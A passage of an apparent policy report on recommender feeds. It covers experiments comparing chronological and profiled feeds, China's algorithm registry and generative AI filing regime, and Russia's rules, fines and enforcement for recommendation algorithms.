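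Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of the asymmetry. New users of the profiled feed started following more conservative activists. If they had gone back to a chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left. Someone who turns profiling off after years of using it keeps a list of followed accounts that the recommender helped build, so the old ranking still affects the new feed. Guess's participants were in the same position because they came from Meta's default feeds.

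This weakens the case for an off-switch, because nearly everyone who could use one today has already spent a long time with profiling on. New users might benefit more if they started with a non-profiled feed, but the X experiment did not assign new users to a feed. The effect appeared among existing users who had chosen the chronological feed, and they may have been easier to influence than the others.

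Other experiments have changed attitudes by redesigning the ranking instead of removing it. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a browser extension rearranged the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 people over six months. Four of the five new rankings aimed to reduce polarisation, one of them by giving more weight to posts that challenge political stereotypes. Polarisation fell. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Twitter users felt worse about their political opponents after reading posts picked by the engagement-based ranking than after reading posts from a chronological feed. People answered questions about each post right after reading it, so the survey could pick up reactions that fade within days.

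On Bluesky, the engagement-based feed made people think partisan hostility was greater, and they underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. So a feed can change how people see their opponents without changing their own party loyalty. A chronological feed drops some posts that make people angry and brings in others that the platform's ranking would have pushed down. It isn't designed to reduce hostility, so the experiments conflict less than they appear to.

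### Wellbeing

There is much less evidence on wellbeing. Gauthier and colleagues asked about happiness and life satisfaction and found no significant effect after seven weeks. On Bluesky, people whose redesigned feed showed fewer toxic posts and fewer posts from the most prolific users enjoyed the platform more after the election than people with the engagement-based feed. Northwestern University reports that difference for the redesigned feed, not the chronological one, and enjoying an app is not the same as being happier. These experiments give little support to the idea that turning profiling off improves users' mood, though seven weeks may be too short to see an effect on something as broad as life satisfaction.

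### People who choose to switch

Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but it also gives the chronological feed to many people who would never have asked for it. People who look for a switch are unusual almost by definition. On X, the 24% who were already using the chronological feed were slightly older than the others, used X more often, and were more likely to have a degree (63% against 56%) and to use X for serious news (73% against 68%). Giving the groups the same mix of ages, education and so on did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that other traits, such as a desire for control, could still contribute to it.

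People who choose a different feed could react either more or less strongly than people assigned one in an experiment. A news reader who already follows 300 well-chosen accounts may find the chronological feed just as absorbing as the profiled one. Someone who turns off profiling to stop scrolling at midnight may cut their use far more than the average experiment participant.

Users assigned to a feed also have a reason to keep using it. Participants on X received $2.50 for keeping to their assigned feed and completing the final survey, and 85% said they had kept to it always or most of the time. An ordinary user who finds the chronological feed dull can switch back the same day. The experiments therefore measure the effect of using a feed for weeks, which many people who try switching will never do.

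Researchers can study choice and assignment together. *Political and affective polarisation in a democracy in crisis* describes a Spanish survey panel in which researchers randomly assigned some participants to read an article from a like-minded news outlet, an opposing one or an entertainment outlet, and let others choose from the same list. With feeds, researchers could keep one random group on the profiled feed and let another choose between that feed and the alternative. The comparison would then reflect the reactions of people who want the alternative.

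### Take-up times effect

The effect of a switch on a whole platform depends on how many people use it and how much it changes things for them:

average change per user = take-up × average effect on those who switch

A hypothetical platform has 10 million users who each spend 60 minutes a day on it. If 3% switch permanently to the non-profiled feed and each then spends 10 fewer minutes a day on the platform, average use falls by 0.03 × 10 = 0.3 minutes (18 seconds), or 0.5%. The total reduction is still 50,000 hours a day, all of it from 300,000 people whose use has fallen by a sixth. A regulator who looked only at the average could easily miss a change that those people value.

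An estimate can be wrong if it uses the effect from an experiment that assigned users to a feed. The first three rows of the table keep take-up at 3% and vary only how strongly the switchers react. All figures are again invented.

| Case | Take-up | Effect per switcher | Average change per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchers react like assigned users | 3% | −10 minutes | −18 seconds |
| Switchers are mostly keen news readers | 3% | −4 minutes | −7 seconds |
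| Switchers mostly want to scroll less | 3% | −20 minutes | −36 seconds |
| The switch becomes much easier to find | 30% | −6 minutes | −108 seconds |

The effect per switcher is smaller in the last row because an easier switch would attract people who care less about switching. Multiplying the old effect by the new take-up would give 180 seconds instead of 108.

The free-choice experiment would avoid this mistake. If people who have the choice average 59.7 minutes a day and people who must keep the profiled feed average 60, the difference of 0.3 minutes is already the total effect. Dividing it by the 3% take-up gives 10 minutes per switcher. Detecting a 0.3-minute difference would take a huge sample, so in practice only the platform could run the experiment.

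The formula leaves out any effect that one person's switch has on other people, which is small when few people switch. If many do, they stop liking and sharing the posts that the profiled feed used to show them, so the recommender has less data to use when it ranks posts for everyone else. In the model of a chronological feed for all users, retweets fell by 1.5 per user on average but rose in about a third of the months, so the direction of the total effect seems to depend on when researchers measure it. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* limited what users could see to accounts they had retweeted before, so it could not capture the discovery of new ones.

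The formula also leaves out creators. People who post for a living write for the feed that most of their audience uses, so a 3% take-up gives them no reason to change. If half of their audience moved to chronological feeds, provoking angry replies would bring them fewer new readers, while posting 20 times a day would bring them more attention from existing followers. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that the experiment on Facebook and Instagram could not detect such changes in what creators post, because it measured users' reactions and not how ranking affects what people produce. To detect them, researchers would have to change the feeds of whole communities at once, for long enough that creators noticed the difference in their audience.

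## China's algorithm registry: what is filed and what the regulator does with it

A regulator that understands how a feed works and can order changes to it can alter the feed for everyone at once, without relying on users to find a setting. Chinese companies have to tell the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) something about how their algorithms work when they register them. Since late 2024, officials have also pressured the largest platforms into changing their products, but there is little public evidence that the filings helped them do so.

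### From launch to filing number

Only services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people have to file. The filing rules don't define these services, so lawyers use the definition in the CAC's separate rules on security assessments. Wang Yuwei and Yang Xinru of the law firm Guantao write in *企业如何正确认识算法备案?* ("How should companies understand algorithm filing?") that the definition covers forums, chat groups, short video, live streaming and any other service through which people can voice opinions or organise. They advise companies to read it broadly, since any service that supplies information to the public may count.

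The Provisions, in the translation by Toner and colleagues, set out the procedure:

1. The company files online within ten working days of starting the service.
2. The CAC or its provincial office has 30 working days to respond. If the papers are complete, it grants the filing, issues a number and publishes the entry. If not, it refuses and explains why.
3. The company displays the number prominently in its app or on its website, with a link to the public entry.
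4. The company reports any change to the filed information within ten working days, and cancels the filing within 20 working days of closing the service.

Under the rules, officials check only whether the file is complete, and a service can run for about eight weeks without a filing number (10 working days to file, then 30 for officials to process it). Practice seems to be stricter. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, describe filing as a condition of entering the market. Some app stores have removed apps that did not comply, and they now ask for a filing number before they list a new one. A new app that depends on those stores therefore can't launch first and file within the ten days.

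### What the company hands over

The CAC's February 2022 user manual for the registry shows most of the screens. The newsletter Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants* goes through them in order. A company first enters its name, address, business licence and number of monthly users. It then explains how people reach each function of the product and describes what the function does in fewer than 500 Chinese characters. For the algorithm itself, it enters the type, version and launch date, then uploads a security self-assessment and the text it proposes to publish, in files of up to 20 megabytes each.

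Another page covers the algorithm's "detailed attributes", including a description of up to 200 characters, about a short paragraph. The company chooses the field of use from a menu and states whether the inputs include biometric or identity data. The page also has fields for naming and describing the training datasets. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, treated the list of datasets as compulsory and as the most detailed requirement in the manual. Pekingnology read the same screens but took those fields to be optional. If so, a company could leave the most revealing part of the form blank.

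The manual has no screenshots of the pages on "algorithm strategy" and on risks and their prevention, and it shows no place to upload source code or a trained model. Sheehan and Du concluded that the registry does not give officials direct access to code or models, although some observers had assumed it did.

Most of the technical substance must therefore be in the self-assessment. By the time Pi and colleagues studied the system, the CAC was supplying separate templates for seven types of algorithm, including recommendation, ranking, search and work dispatch. For recommendation and ranking, companies must mainly address bias, manipulation and users' autonomy. They also describe their personalisation controls and protections for young people, and name an employee responsible for the algorithm, with proof of identity and employment.

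Liu Tianlong (2025), a Chinese legal scholar, is more critical. In *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* ("Filing duties of algorithmic recommendation providers: difficulties and improvements"), Liu describes the required contents as generic and complains that the rules do not require more detail for riskier algorithms. Both accounts can be true, because a template written for recommenders can still require the same information from a small recipe app and from Douyin.

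### What the public gets to read

The CAC publishes new entries in batches, as Word documents that give each algorithm's name, category, owner, product, purpose and filing number. To search the whole register, users have to download the documents and combine them. The registry's website also has a description of each algorithm, usually one page long. According to Liu, companies largely decide what these descriptions contain.

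Pekingnology translated Douyin's entry in the week the first batch came out. Douyin said it uses data about a person's device, location and behaviour, including clicks, searches and purchases. A deep-learning model estimates how likely the person is to interact with each video, and Douyin then applies "sorting, scattering, intervention" before it shows the result. It also mixes in categories the user has rarely watched and adds a random item each time, to avoid an "information cocoon", a feed that contains only what a user already likes.

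Like the explanations that platforms publish in Europe, the entry gives no weights. "Intervention" could cover anything from an automatic filter to an employee moving a video up or down. The statements about variety are the most useful, because a tester could set up accounts that watch only fishing videos and check whether anything else appears. But the only amount given for unfamiliar categories is "a certain portion", which could mean one video in five or one in five hundred.

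Weibo, a social network similar to X, published a formula for its list of trending searches:

score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

In an invented example, a celebrity scandal scores 50, 30 and 20, which add up to 100, and a coefficient of 0.6 reduces the total to 60 points. A flood warning that scores 30, 20 and 20 with a coefficient of 1 gets 70 points and ranks higher. Weibo did not disclose how it measures any of the four quantities, and Sheehan and Du thought that someone who knew nothing about this algorithm could have guessed the formula.

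At a meeting organised by a CAC bureau in March 2025, Weibo's chief executive, Wang Gaofei, said that Weibo had been working with media outlets since 2024 to get more "positive energy" topics onto the trending list, and that it gave them extra traffic. The news site Guangming Online reports the speech in *今天,我们需要什么样的互联网算法* ("What kind of internet algorithms do we need today?"). By Weibo's own count, media outlets were the source of 96% of the trending topics on social and current affairs in 2024. A reader of the formula in the 2022 text would not have expected this arrangement, though Weibo may have told the CAC about it in the confidential part of its filing, or updated the public entry since.

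### Numbers and penalties

The registry's first batch, in August 2022, contained 30 algorithms. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 companies and other bodies as of November 2025. About 87% of these entries concern generative AI, so most of the growth has little to do with feeds. All other types together account for roughly 740 entries. About three-quarters of the registrants have a single entry, while Tencent has 33 and ByteDance, Douyin's owner, has 23.

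Some companies have a financial reason to register. Shenzhen offers subsidies of up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm, ten times the maximum fine for failing to file. The number of registered algorithms is therefore a poor measure of how many companies fear the CAC.

If a company hasn't filed, officials warn it and set a deadline for correcting the breach. They can fine it only if it refuses or the circumstances are serious. If a company obtained its filing number by submitting false documents or concealing relevant facts, the CAC cancels the filing, and in serious cases it also suspends the service's updates and imposes a fine in the same range. No cancellation for false information appears to be public, which could mean that companies file honestly, officials seldom check, or officials handle such cases privately.

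MLex's *China regulator summons Sanya company over algorithm security lapses* (2026) reports one known case of a missing filing. The internet regulator in Sanya, a city on the island of Hainan, summoned an unnamed company and told it to complete its registration by a deadline. The regulator objected that the company had offered recommendations to the public without first filing or assessing its security. The Provisions allow ten working days after launch for the filing, so the complaint suggests that officials now expect companies to file before launch.

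The CAC's local offices summoned 5,811 websites and platforms in 2025 and fined 521 operators, according to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026). Those figures cover everything from illegal content to data security, so they are little help in judging how the regulator uses the registry.

### The campaign of 2024–25

From November 2024 to 14 February 2025, the CAC and the three other bodies behind the Provisions ran a campaign against what they saw as typical abuses of algorithms. It targeted information cocoons, manipulated trending lists, the treatment of delivery riders and other gig workers, higher prices for loyal customers, and poor protection of groups such as children and the elderly. Companies had until the end of December to inspect themselves, and officials were to evaluate the results in January, according to Fortune (2024).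 The state magazine Beijing Review wrote that the involvement of the Ministry of Public Security pointed to criminal investigations as well.

Officials gave companies a checklist, which Cai Ming, also of Guantao, explains in *"清朗行动"视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考* ("Algorithm compliance from the perspective of the 'Clear and Bright' campaign"). The checklist fills some gaps in the rules on user controls. For example, turning recommendations off must not disrupt normal use of the app, and the app may not keep urging users to turn them back on. Shops must charge everyone the same base price for the same product and give users the real reason when they fail to get a coupon.

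Cai points out that the reports companies file with the CAC usually cover the internal security rules that the checklist requires. The checklist also requires evidence that companies follow those rules. A platform with a trending list has to keep logs of the time, each topic's rank and the data behind its popularity score, ready for inspectors. These logs are a much stronger form of disclosure than the filing, because an official could use them to recalculate Weibo's list for a particular hour and spot a topic whose place the data did not justify. From the formula alone, the official would know only how Weibo claims to rank topics.

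The filings may still have helped inspectors decide where to look. Cai advises companies to describe their measures against information cocoons in both the self-assessment and the public text, using a flow chart or pseudocode if necessary, and to keep the supporting data. This advice suggests that lawyers expect officials to compare a company's filings with its practices.

The CAC announced results on 22 May 2025. Dou (2025) reports in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down* that Douyin had added a page where users can review what they recently watched and adjust their preferences. Xiaohongshu, a social shopping app, had a similar tool and an "Explore More" button. The CAC also credited Weibo, WeChat, Kuaishou and Bilibili with improving user choice, variety and transparency. But an official conceded that some features did not work well, the quality of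 recommended content was low and feeds still fell short of public expectations. The CAC promised regular inspections. It published no figures with its verdict, so outsiders can't tell whether people who pressed "Explore More" saw a wider range of posts a week later.

### What prompted each change

Platforms announced other changes during and after the campaign, and the CAC took further action against some of them. The table shows what companies and officials have made public about the reasons.

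| Change or order | Who announced it | Known background | Filing mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference tools on Douyin and Xiaohongshu | CAC | The campaign | No |
| Douyin's website explaining its algorithm, 2025 | Douyin | Douyin presents it as its own policy; it followed the campaign's start | No |
| Meituan's plan to end fines for late deliveries | Meituan | Talks with regulators, and a new competitor | No |
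| Weibo's labels explaining trending searches | Weibo | Regulators had earlier summoned Weibo | No |
| Orders to Kuaishou and Toutiao, September 2025 | CAC | Content visible on their trending lists | No |
| Order to the company in Sanya, March 2026 | Local regulator | Missing filing and security assessment | **Yes: its absence was the breach** |

Meituan, China's largest food delivery company, is the clearest example of a change with mixed causes. It published its rules for assigning orders, took steps against rider fatigue and promised to phase out deductions for late deliveries by the end of 2025. The Securities Times article *平台算法从"黑箱"走向透明* ("Platform algorithms move from 'black box' to transparency"; Wang Xiaowei, 2025) quotes a researcher at a government-linked institute who attributed the change partly to JD, an online retailer that had entered food delivery and was paying riders' social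 insurance. Meituan might therefore have treated its riders better in 2025 even if regulators had not reviewed its filing.

Public complaints probably influenced the choice of targets. The checklist describes information cocoons and repetitive recommendations as problems that internet users care about, and riders' dangerous working conditions were a national controversy before the Provisions took effect. But the published accounts do not link any of these product changes to a particular complaint.

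GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration Department lawfully investigates and handles the case* (2025) reports that the CAC issued an order against Kuaishou in September 2025 because its main trending list featured celebrity gossip. Three days later, GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully investigated and dealt with the case* (2025) reported a similar order against the news app Toutiao. Officials could see both lists on an ordinary phone, so they did not need to know how either app calculates its ranking. In Kuaishou's case, they relied mainly on rules about online content.

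In several cases, official pressure came first and led to the disclosure. Douyin announced ten transparency measures in January 2025, while the campaign was under way, and opened its website in March. A year later it released an interactive demonstration in which visitors can drag a slider to add randomness and watch a sample feed become more varied. Huanqiu (2026), in *抖音上线"算法体验"小程序* ("Douyin launches an 'algorithm experience' mini-program"), reports more than 2 million visits to the site in under a year. That figure doesn't show how many people visited or whether any of them changed a setting afterwards. The demonstration uses simulated users, so it can't show how much randomness Douyin adds to a real feed.

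In Douyin's explanations, company engineer Liu Chang said that Douyin hardly relies on labels for videos or users and instead estimates directly what each user will do with each video. If so, users who edit their interest tags may affect their recommendations less than they think.

Some observers quoted in the Securities Times dismissed certain platforms' disclosures as disguised advertising. Companies described their improvements but not their core rules, and claimed to behave ethically without third-party confirmation. An investment manager also doubted that platforms would give up practices on which their business depends. Ending fines for delivery riders is comparatively easy, but a company whose income depends on habit-forming feeds has much more to lose by making them less so.

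### From recommendations to generative AI

The CAC has reused the registry for newer technology. Rules issued in late 2022 extended filing to "deep synthesis", software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video, and to the companies that supply the technology behind such services. Rules on generative AI followed in July 2023. They refer back to the registry, but in practice officials also created a second, much more demanding procedure.

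The pseudonymous author Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through both procedures between April and June 2024. The lawyers regarded the original registration as largely a formality. For a public-facing chatbot or image generator, it is usually only the start:

| | Algorithm registration | Generative AI filing |
|---|---|---|
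| Handled by | Central CAC, online | Provincial CAC offices, with the central CAC |
| Timing | Up to ten working days after launch, by law | Before launch |
| Main documents | Form and self-assessment | Self-assessment, service agreement, rules for labelling training data, blocked keywords, test questions |
| Official testing | None reported | Yes, sometimes over several rounds |
| Typical duration | 30 working days, by law | Two to five months |

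The company gives officials test accounts so that they can try the model before its public release. If they dislike its answers, the company retrains it and submits it again. Several of the lawyers believed that the CAC had passed some testing to outside agencies. All of them expected the tests to centre on content, which in China includes political content. Pi and colleagues note that this mixture of paperwork, consultation and testing has no explicit legal basis, though one lawyer said that "formal law-making may follow later."

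The CAC had approved 190 generative AI services by August 2024 and 748 by the end of 2025, according to Bit Wise and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert gives 796 for the end of February 2026, and the CAC announced 72 more in May. The CAC does not publish refusals. A company whose model falls short can keep adjusting and resubmitting it, so some models may stay in the queue indefinitely and never appear as failures.

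Testing shows officials how a system behaves, which a written description cannot do, but the results go out of date. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 records and found that new versions of a model mostly don't appear in them. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, two quite different models, share a single entry. The records could miss even more changes to recommenders, because a company has to report changes only to what it filed, and it may never have filed its weights.

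### Knowledge, licence or paperwork

Chinese legal scholars disagree about the legal nature of a filing. Liu describes four views of it, as a licence, an official confirmation, a notification, or a record for later supervision. Liu prefers the last, arguing that officials review the form of the documents and not their substance. Western scholars have had a similar argument about generative AI. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who considered filing mere registration, while Matt Sheehan considered it closer to a licence because officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with the model.

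For generative AI, the evidence favours Sheehan. Officials test models before launch and can keep them off the market, which has more effect than the filed documents alone would. The word "licence" fits recommenders less well. An app store may refuse an app that has no number, but the rules require officials to grant one whenever the papers are complete. No company is publicly known to have redesigned its feed to get a number.

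Sheehan and Du offered a third interpretation in 2022. They argued that before the registry, officials "didn't know what they didn't know", and that they could learn what to ask for next even from thin filings. The CAC's later move from short forms to a checklist and logs fits this view reasonably well. But the campaign's topics were already in the 2022 Provisions and in the news, so officials could have written the checklist without reading any filings. It is also uncertain how well they can use technical detail. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance's staff had to use metaphors and simple language to explain their algorithms to the CAC. Pi and colleagues likewise doubt that officials can verify everything companies now submit.

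The registry's most practical benefit may simply be that it gives the CAC a list of who runs which algorithm, how many people use the product and which employee is responsible. An official planning an inspection would want this information even if the technical description were useless.

Outsiders can't determine how much the filings matter, because officials must keep confidential any commercial secrets they learn during assessments and inspections, and the CAC publishes neither the self-assessments nor its evaluations of them. The absence of any mention of filings in the table above is therefore weak evidence that inspectors ignored them. An inspector might have found a contradiction between Douyin's self-assessment and its logs and had the company change the feed. The public would have seen a new button and an official statement without learning that the filing had led to the change.

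## Russia's notices, inspections and blocking powers

Russian companies don't have to file anything about their algorithms unless Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, demands it. Otherwise, Roskomnadzor sees only what a service publishes for everyone. Article 10.2-2 of Russia's information law, which Federal Law 408-FZ added in 2023, lets Roskomnadzor demand more. If a service then fails to correct a breach, Roskomnadzor can order it to stop making recommendations and eventually block it. More than three years after the article took effect, there seems to be no public case in which Roskomnadzor went through all these steps.

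### Which recommendations count

The article applies only when a service chooses what to show by analysing data on the preferences of users in Russia. Denuo's *New law on recommendation algorithms* (2023), a law firm's guide, gives the example of an online shop. The law doesn't apply if the shop suggests a games console to everyone who buys a television, but it does if the shop suggests the console to a particular customer because of their region, past purchases or device. The law also doesn't cover search results that depend only on the terms and filters a user has set.

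The law's scope is wide within that limit. mv.legal's *Russia introduces new rules for online services*, another law firm's summary, includes online banking. Denuo's *New fines for breaching rules on authentication and application of recommendation technology* (2026) adds chatbots that tailor their suggestions to the conversation. The law has no test, such as use of the Russian language, for when a foreign service analyses the preferences of Russian users, but mv.legal had no doubt that the law covers foreign services popular in Russia.

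The DSA treats even a list of the newest posts as a recommender system. But Denuo reads Russia's law to mean that a news site would no longer need a notice or an explanation if it replaced its personalised feed with the same list of articles for every visitor.

### The notice and the contact address

Roskomnadzor suggests a single sentence for the notice: "Recommendation technologies are used on this information resource." A service may put it on any page. The web page of the newspaper Izvestia's report on the new fines, *В РФ ввели штрафы за авторизацию пользователей через зарубежные сервисы* (2026) ("Russia introduces fines for logging users in through foreign services"), has the notice and a "Read more" link between a line about the site's state funding and the newspaper's registration details. Readers who spot the notice learn that Izvestia personalises something, but not which of the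 headlines around the article it chose for them.

The service must also publish its owner's name and an email address for legally significant messages. Users can send complaints to that address, and it also helps the regulator, because the deadlines for responding start on the day the owner receives Roskomnadzor's letter.

Lawyers were unsure how much detail the longer document, the recommendation rules, had to include. Denuo asked whether a company must name the groups it sorts users into or only say that it sorts them. Because of trade secrets and frequent changes to recommenders, Denuo advised clients to give only a high-level description unless Roskomnadzor asked for more, which helps explain why some texts are as vague as Cyberprotect's.

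### From a letter to a blocked site

Pepeliaev Group and mv.legal describe the enforcement procedure:

1. Roskomnadzor finds signs of a breach. It may demand information about the recommender and access to its software and hardware, and the owner has 10 days to respond.
2. If Roskomnadzor confirms the breach, it tells the owner to correct it, normally within 10 days.
3. If the owner doesn't, Roskomnadzor orders the service to stop recommending. The owner has 24 hours to comply.
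4. If the service carries on, Roskomnadzor can have telecoms operators block it until the owner corrects the breach and reports this.

A service that ignored every letter could therefore lose its Russian audience in about three weeks (10 + 10 + 1 days), plus the time Roskomnadzor takes to assess the system.

Officials could learn far more from access to the software than from a published description, but they need a reason to ask for it. An inspection would be most useful for finding a hidden preference for certain accounts. That breach is also the least likely to prompt an inspection, because it leaves few outward signs, while anyone can see a missing notice or a banned video being recommended.

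The article covers only personalised recommendations, so a service that obeyed a stop order could presumably still show everyone the same list. The order would then turn off personalisation for all users, whereas the off-switch dropped from the Russian bill would have let each user decide.

### Fines after almost 33 months

When the article took effect in October 2023, it mentioned administrative and criminal liability, but neither the administrative code nor the criminal code contained a matching offence. A company could wait for Roskomnadzor's letter, publish its documents within 10 days and pay no fine. Blocking was also an unlikely punishment for a small shop that had only forgotten to publish an email address.

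Many large companies complied quickly anyway. Pzapiska reported that Yandex, several VK services, the video site Rutube, the film services Wink and Premier, and the marketplaces Ozon and Wildberries had published their rules by 7 October 2023. Big Russian companies evidently did not need fines to make them publish, though they may have needed the threat of blocking.

Denuo had predicted in 2023 that fines were only a matter of time. A bill reached the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, on 14 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Code of Administrative Offenses (Bill No. 1069392-8) establishing fines*. President Putin signed it on 26 June 2026, adding Article 13.56 to the Administrative Offences Code. For companies, the fines are as follows:

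| Breach | Fine for a company, in roubles |
|---|---|
| First breach of the recommendation requirements | 500,000–700,000 |
| Repeated breach | 1–1.4 million |
| Ignoring an order to stop recommending | 1–1.4 million |
| Ignoring such an order again | Up to 2.8 million |

*Штрафы до 5 млн руб введут для администраторов сайтов и провайдеров* ("Fines of up to 5 million roubles for site administrators and providers"), a 2026 report by the legal news agency RAPSI, also gives the fines for individuals. For a first breach, private citizens pay 10,000–20,000 roubles and company officers pay 30,000–50,000. Both fines roughly double for anyone who ignores a stop order.

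The highest fine for a company's first breach was worth about $9,750 in June 2026, which is a lot for a small shop but very little for a company the size of Yandex. The same range of fines applies whether a company fails to list a contact address or runs a recommender that infringes other people's rights, so a court has little room to punish the second much more severely.

Fines make it more expensive to wait for a letter from Roskomnadzor before complying. In an invented example, a shop would have to pay a lawyer 40,000 roubles to draft its documents, and it expects a 10% chance of being checked. Under the old rules, waiting had an expected cost of 0.1 × 40,000 = 4,000 roubles. Adding a fine of 500,000 roubles raises the expected cost to 0.1 × 540,000 = 54,000 roubles, which is more than the 40,000 roubles for complying straight away. This assumes that Roskomnadzor would seek a fine without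 first giving the shop 10 days to correct the breach. If it always allows the 10 days, waiting is still cheaper.

Large Russian companies could lose more from a stop order than from the fines. The online retailers estimated lost sales of over 100 billion roubles a year, or about 270 million a day. A company that accounted for a tenth of this would lose 27 million roubles a day, nearly ten times the maximum fine for repeatedly ignoring an order. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, the company would lose more in a day than most of the fines would cost it.

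### Foreign companies

The law covers YouTube as well as Rutube, but Russia may be unable to collect a fine from YouTube's owner. ComNews' *Появились штрафы за нарушение правил авторизации и использования рекомендательных алгоритмов* (2026) ("Fines introduced for breaking the rules on logging in and on recommendation algorithms") quotes Russian lawyers on this. Shermet Kurbanov of SL Legal said other countries do not enforce Russian decisions on administrative liability, so it is doubtful that Russia could collect from a company with no assets in Russia. Alexey Golovchenko of ENSO said another law requires foreign internet companies to open a Russian office, and the state has less leverage over those that haven't. Anna Afinogenova of Solntsev and Partners said the recommendation rules apply in full to a site owned by a foreign company's Russian subsidiary.

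Recent fines under other provisions support these doubts. In October 2026 a Moscow magistrate fined Google, TikTok, Wikimedia and Pinterest 10 million roubles each for repeatedly refusing to comply with Russian legal requirements, according to RAPSI's *Суд оштрафовал Google, TikTok и Pinterest за нарушение законодательства РФ* (2026) ("Court fines Google, TikTok and Pinterest for breaking Russian law"). A fine of 2.8 million roubles over its recommendations is unlikely to persuade Google to comply if fines of 10 million don't.

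Blocking is also a weak threat against a service that most Russians already struggle to reach. Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025) found that Instagram, Facebook and YouTube were largely unusable in Russia without a VPN to get around the restrictions. The sanctions are therefore strongest against Russian companies, although the bill's author had complained mainly about Western social networks.

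### No public cases or inspection figures

As of early December 2026, no fine under Article 13.56 seems to be public. Roskomnadzor also does not appear to have published how many recommenders it has inspected, how many breaches it has found or how often it has ordered a service to stop recommending.

Telegram received one of the October fines, 3.8 million roubles, under Article 13.41, according to Moskva 24's *Суд в Москве назначил Telegram и Google по 3,8 млн руб штрафа* (2026) ("Moscow court fines Telegram and Google 3.8 million roubles each"). Article 13.41 covers failures to delete or restrict access to banned material, so the October fines are not the first cases under the recommendation rules.

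Article 13.56 was less than six months old at that point, so the lack of fines is not very informative. Since 2023, Roskomnadzor has been able to order services to stop making recommendations, and the lack of known orders is harder to interpret. Companies may correct their mistakes after the first letter, or officials may rarely check. Roskomnadzor may also settle matters with Russian companies informally, in which case the law could affect feeds without any public record.

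Roskomnadzor's blocking totals don't show whether any pages were blocked because their owners broke the recommendation rules. The regulator blocked 1.289 million web pages in 2025, 59% more than in 2024, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Blocks Record 1.3M Web Pages in 2025* (2026). The newspaper also gives totals by subject, including 229,300 pages for drugs and 170,300 for LGBTQ+ themes.

It would be most useful for Roskomnadzor to publish the reasons for its letters. These would show whether the regulator mainly enforces the article as consumer law, by pursuing missing notices and documents, or uses it to control content, by objecting to the items that feeds recommend. A count of its requests for access to software would also show whether inspectors had tried to learn anything that an ordinary user couldn't see. Without this information, nobody can tell whether the law has changed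 any Russian feed.

### The bill on AI-made content

In September 2026, deputies from the New People party proposed adding the first user control to Article 10.2-2. According to ComNews' *Депутаты предложили дать возможность убирать ИИ-контент из рекомендаций* (2026) ("Deputies propose letting users remove AI content from recommendations"), users could tell a service not to recommend text, pictures, sound or video created or substantially altered with AI. They could still find such material by searching, following a link or opening a saved collection. The deputies wanted the change to take effect on 1 September 2027.

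The government opposed the bill, as ComNews' *Правительство не поддержало законопроект об отключении ИИ-контента в рекомендациях* (2026) ("Government does not support bill on switching off AI content in recommendations") reports. It objected that the bill had no criteria for AI-made material and no procedure for establishing that someone had used AI. Platforms often can't reliably detect AI use, so creators who disclose it would lose viewers while those who conceal it would keep them.

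Invented figures show how strong this incentive could be. If 30% of users turn the setting on, a creator who labels a video loses 30% of the audience that recommendations could bring. If the platform detects one in five unlabelled AI videos, the expected loss for a creator who doesn't label the video is only 0.2 × 30% = 6%.

Several of the specialists ComNews consulted agreed that the bill needed work. Dmitry Pshichenko, who runs the IT company MetaCode, said that almost all professional content now passes through AI tools for tasks such as noise reduction and colour correction, so "substantially altered" could cover nearly everything. Alexander Zoloev of the law firm Intellect suggested clear criteria, watermarks or metadata, and penalties for concealing the use of AI. Penalties would make concealment less attractive only if someone could prove it, which again depends on detecting AI use.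 Elizaveta Saikina of the law firm Sled thought the bill reflected real public demand but that its mechanism needed substantial revision.

The government's objection doesn't apply to an ordinary off-switch for profiling, because a platform would only have to stop using data it already knows it is using. It wouldn't have to work out how anyone made a video. If the aim is to give users more control, the button that Yandex and VK opposed would be easier to define and check than the setting proposed in 2026.

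### The call to switch off Telegram's recommendations

Telegram gave its paying users a new "News" button in late 2026. It opens an endless feed of posts from channels on many subjects, and other users were due to get it shortly, according to BFM.ru's *В премиум-версии Telegram появилась своя лента новостей* (2026) ("Telegram's premium version gets its own news feed"). Complaints soon followed that the feed was recommending Ukrainian channels.

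On 3 December the defence ministry's television channel, Zvezda, published *В РФ потребовали отключить рекомендации Telegram из-за украинских пабликов* (2026) ("Call in Russia to switch off Telegram's recommendations over Ukrainian channels"). In it, Vitaly Borodin, an activist who heads the Federal Project for Security and the Fight against Corruption, urged Roskomnadzor to demand that Telegram disable its recommendation feed for Russian users until it could filter out banned material. Zvezda reported no response from the regulator. Under Article 10.2-2, Roskomnadzor would have to give Telegram time to correct a breach before issuing such an order.

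Borodin also wanted Telegram to disclose the criteria its algorithm uses, even though the law has required a general explanation since 2023. He advised users to turn off recommendations in the app's settings, so Telegram seems to offer a control that Russian law doesn't require. He mainly objected to what the feed showed, and he wanted a stop order to change that. This is evidence only of how one activist would like Roskomnadzor to use its powers.

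### Information for users or control over content

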